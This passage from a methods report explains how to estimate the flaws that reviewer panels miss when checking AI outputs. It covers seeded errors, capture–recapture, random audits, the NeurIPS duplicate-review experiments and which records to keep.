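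*RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve AI models as reviewers of code that describes computer hardware. On the same designs, the models missed 28 of 504 bugs that a language model had produced, but only 9 of 504 that researchers had planted by altering correct code. This is likely because a planted bug changes one visible symbol, whereas a model's own bug sits in code that the model generated to look right. If this applies to people, planted errors will be least representative of the subtle failures that a panel most needs to catch.

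Planted errors can also bias the estimate the other way. According to *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018), earlier research found that faults planted by hand could make a set of software tests look worse than it was at finding real bugs. Litvak's first set of planted errors in the psychology papers was useless because AI models caught them too easily. To make the errors harder to catch, the later set relied on deleting information as well as changing it.

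In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors at three levels, from subtle to blatant, and reported the catch rate for each. They put only four errors in each copy of a paper so that it would resemble a normal one, and included untouched copies to measure false alarms. A review team can also ask experienced colleagues to pick out the planted errors from a mix of planted and natural ones, then discard the planted errors that look artificial.

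Reusing the model's own past mistakes is better still, because they have the right style. But a collection of them will leave out any mistakes that nobody has noticed.

Even realistic seeded errors may come in the wrong proportions. If a third of them are false citations but nearly all the natural errors are omissions, the average catch rate will be a poor guide to how much the panel misses. Litvak acknowledges that the seeded mix may not match the natural one, as do Zubeldia and colleagues. Litvak considers estimating the natural mix from what reviewers find, counting each find as ten if they catch only a tenth of that type. This doesn't work for types they never catch, because there are no finds to multiply.

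Ghanem suggests dividing a reviewer's miss rate on the model's own (natural) flaws by their miss rate on separately seeded ones. If all the seeded flaws in the running example were of the visible kind, each reviewer would miss 20% of them but 60% of the natural flaws, a ratio of 3. Ghanem reads a ratio above 1 as a sign that the reviewer tends to fail where the model does, but it could also mean that the seeded flaws were easier for everyone. Either way, the team would learn that its 80% catch rate on seeded flaws is twice its 40% catch rate on natural ones. To make this comparison, the team needs some natural flaws from a source other than the panel.

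### Estimating misses from overlap

Capture–recapture, which biologists developed to count animals, needs no planted errors. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces it to Petersen's 1896 study of fish and, independently, Lincoln's 1930 study of waterfowl. A biologist catches some fish, marks and releases them, and later checks what share of a second catch is marked.

For reviewers, a flaw that the first person finds is a marked fish. Suppose there are N flaws, the first reviewer finds n₁, the second finds n₂, and they have m in common. The second reviewer's catch rate is n₂ ÷ N, which nobody knows. But the second reviewer also found m of the first reviewer's n₁ flaws. If the two err independently, m ÷ n₁ estimates the same catch rate. Setting the two equal gives

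N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

In the running example, if the reviewers' errors are independent, each finds 8 flaws and they share 3.2 on average. The estimate is 8 × 8 ÷ 3.2 = 20, which is correct. If half the flaws are invisible and each reviewer still finds 8, they share 6.4 on average, and the estimate falls to 10 although the true total is still 20. Together the reviewers have found 9.6 flaws, so the estimate implies that they missed 0.4, when they actually missed 10.4.

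Software teams have used the method to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, a practice that *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces to Eick and colleagues. The same paper describes a second danger, which ecologists know well. If a laboratory misreads an animal's genetic sample, it records a "ghost" animal that nobody will catch again, and the estimate comes out too high.

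False alarms can inflate the estimate of how many outputs are flawed. In the running example, each reviewer flags 57 outputs, and any two reviewers have about 5.7 flagged outputs in common. Treating every flag as a real flaw would therefore give an estimate of 575 flawed outputs out of 1,000. Someone has to determine which flags are correct before the calculation can be meaningful.

The estimate is also unreliable when the counts are small. Even if their errors are independent, two reviewers who each find 8 of 20 flaws could easily have 2 or 5 of them in common, which would give estimates of 32 or 13 flaws in total. A common adjustment adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, so that the estimate stays finite when the reviewers find no flaws in common, but Webster and Kemp calculate that standard estimates of this kind are often too small.

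Chang and Zhang show what the estimate is still good for when errors aren't independent. Call the numbers of flaws that only the first reviewer found, only the second found, and both found a, b and m. If finding a flaw is never less likely for one reviewer when the other has found it, the number that both missed is at least

a × b ÷ m.

This is the same estimate, restated as a lower bound. The condition will often hold because some flaws are harder than others for every reviewer. It can fail if the reviewers specialize. If one checks only code and the other only citations, they'll find almost none of the same flaws, and the formula will give a huge number of missed flaws that may not exist. Chang and Zhang advise applying the formula within each specialty.

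In the example with invisible flaws, the bound is 1.6 × 1.6 ÷ 6.4, or 0.4 missed flaws, which is true but useless. A team can use capture–recapture to learn that it is missing a lot, but not to confirm that it is missing little.

### Checking what the panel passed

An audit can narrow the range from the other side. Someone examines a random sample of the outputs that nobody flagged, and the share with flaws is an estimate of the share among all unflagged outputs. Chang and Zhang compare an audit with adding a reviewer, using an invented example in which AI reviewers pick out promising conference papers. The mathematics is the same for finding good papers as for finding flaws.

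Three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts accept 120 of those as good. Of the 120, each reviewer alone nominated 30, each pair nominated 6 without the third, and all three nominated 12. Among the papers the third reviewer didn't nominate, the first two each found 30 good ones alone and 6 together, so by the bound above there are at least 150 good papers that none of the three nominated.

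The organizers can get 200 more expert readings. A fourth reviewer of the same kind would add at most 30 good papers on average. Each of the first three found an average of 30 that the other two missed, and a fourth is no more likely to find a paper that all three missed. An audit of 192 papers chosen at random from the 800 that nobody nominated would find at least 36 good ones on average and estimate the total number missed to within about 50. But a fourth reviewer could require far fewer expert readings, because the experts would read only the new nominations.

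Rare flaws make audits less efficient. In the running example, an any-of-five panel with independent errors leaves an average of only 1.6 flaws among about 760 unflagged outputs. A thorough audit of 192 of those outputs would find 0.4 flaws on average, while a sixth reviewer who read them all would find 0.6. If half the flaws are invisible to ordinary reviewers, about ten remain. The same audit would then find 2.5 on average, and a sixth reviewer would find almost none.

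The team can partly tell these cases apart by checking its records for flaws that only one reviewer flagged. If reviewers' errors are independent, there should be about five, and another reviewer might be worthwhile. There would be almost none if half the flaws were invisible to the panel, because every reviewer would catch the same ten. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would then be a waste, but the records don't show how many flaws remain.

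Chang and Zhang assume that the expert who checks the sample is always right, but an auditor who reads the same material in the same way as the panel will miss the same flaws. The auditor needs something the panel lacked, such as the full patient record, a day to run the code or specialist knowledge. The sample also has to be large, because the flaw rate among unflagged outputs in this example is only 1.3%. By the rule of three, finding no flaws in 300 outputs rules out only a rate much above 1%.

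### Sending the same items to a second panel

The NeurIPS conference has twice tested its reviewing by sending about a tenth of its papers to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran in 2014. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (26%). One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but both accepted only 22 of the same papers, so each rejected about half of what the other accepted.

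Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). The two committees didn't know that a second copy of each paper existed. They disagreed on 203 papers (23%), and on average each rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35%. The results correspond to a kappa of about 0.35.

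On 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions. Anyone who saw only one committee would have thought the case was clear. Their flags for ethical problems overlapped even less, with one committee flagging 23 papers and the other 22, but only 3 in common.

These numbers don't measure errors directly, because acceptance depends partly on taste and on the limited number of places. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people in charge of the disputed papers about them, and in 48% of the responses, they called the paper borderline. But some disagreements did have a right answer, because one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or close earlier work that the other had overlooked. The organizers rejected four papers for what they considered a fatal flaw, although one committee had accepted them.

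If a question has a right answer and two panels disagree, at least one is wrong. Two panels that disagree on 10% of outputs therefore have an average error rate of at least 5%. Disagreement gives no upper limit, because it doesn't count the errors that both panels make. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that choose papers by the number of references, which would always agree but not because their choices were correct.

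The running example shows how little a second panel of similar people can reveal. Suppose two panels of five each require two flags, and half the flaws are invisible. The panels will disagree on about 43 of the 1,000 outputs, almost all of them false alarms by one panel. They will agree on all ten invisible flaws because neither panel can see them.

Discussion can create agreement within one panel, so a second panel is still a useful check. Average scores from the two NeurIPS committees had a correlation of 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after. If discussion had corrected many mistakes about the papers, the correlation should have risen more.

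### Records for measuring shared errors

An organization that wants to know how far its own reviewers make the same mistakes needs to keep more than final verdicts:

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Each reviewer's first verdict on every output, including passes | Later verdicts may copy someone else's, and a list of flags alone doesn't show who missed what |
| The location and type of each alleged error | Two people may flag the same output for different reasons |
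| The sources and AI tools each reviewer used | Reviewers who relied on the same tool may share its errors |
| The version of the model that produced the output | A new model may make errors that the old tests don't cover |
| The final ruling and the evidence for it | These rulings become the reference labels |
| How each flaw came to light (a panel member, seeding, an audit or a later complaint) | Flaws that only the panel found give a biased result |

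The organization can use these records to count the known flaws that one or both reviewers in each pair missed, then calculate the pair's error correlation with the formula given earlier. It should calculate the correlation separately for flawed and sound outputs, and for each type of flaw if it has enough cases. It should also count the known flaws that the whole panel missed, which the correlation doesn't show.

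The last row of the table matters most. If the organization measures the correlation between two reviewers' errors using only flaws that at least one of them flagged, it leaves out every flaw they both missed. In the example with invisible flaws, the correlation would come out at −0.2, as if each reviewer tended to catch what the other missed, when it is really 0.67.

The flaws must therefore come from seeding, audits or later complaints, and the calculation needs many of them. With 20 known flaws, the margin of error on one pair's correlation is about ±0.4 if the true value is near zero, and with 200 it is about ±0.14. If 2% of outputs are flawed, collecting 200 natural flaws would mean thoroughly checking 10,000 outputs. Most organizations will have to rely mainly on seeded flaws and use the natural ones they find to test whether the seeded ones are realistic.
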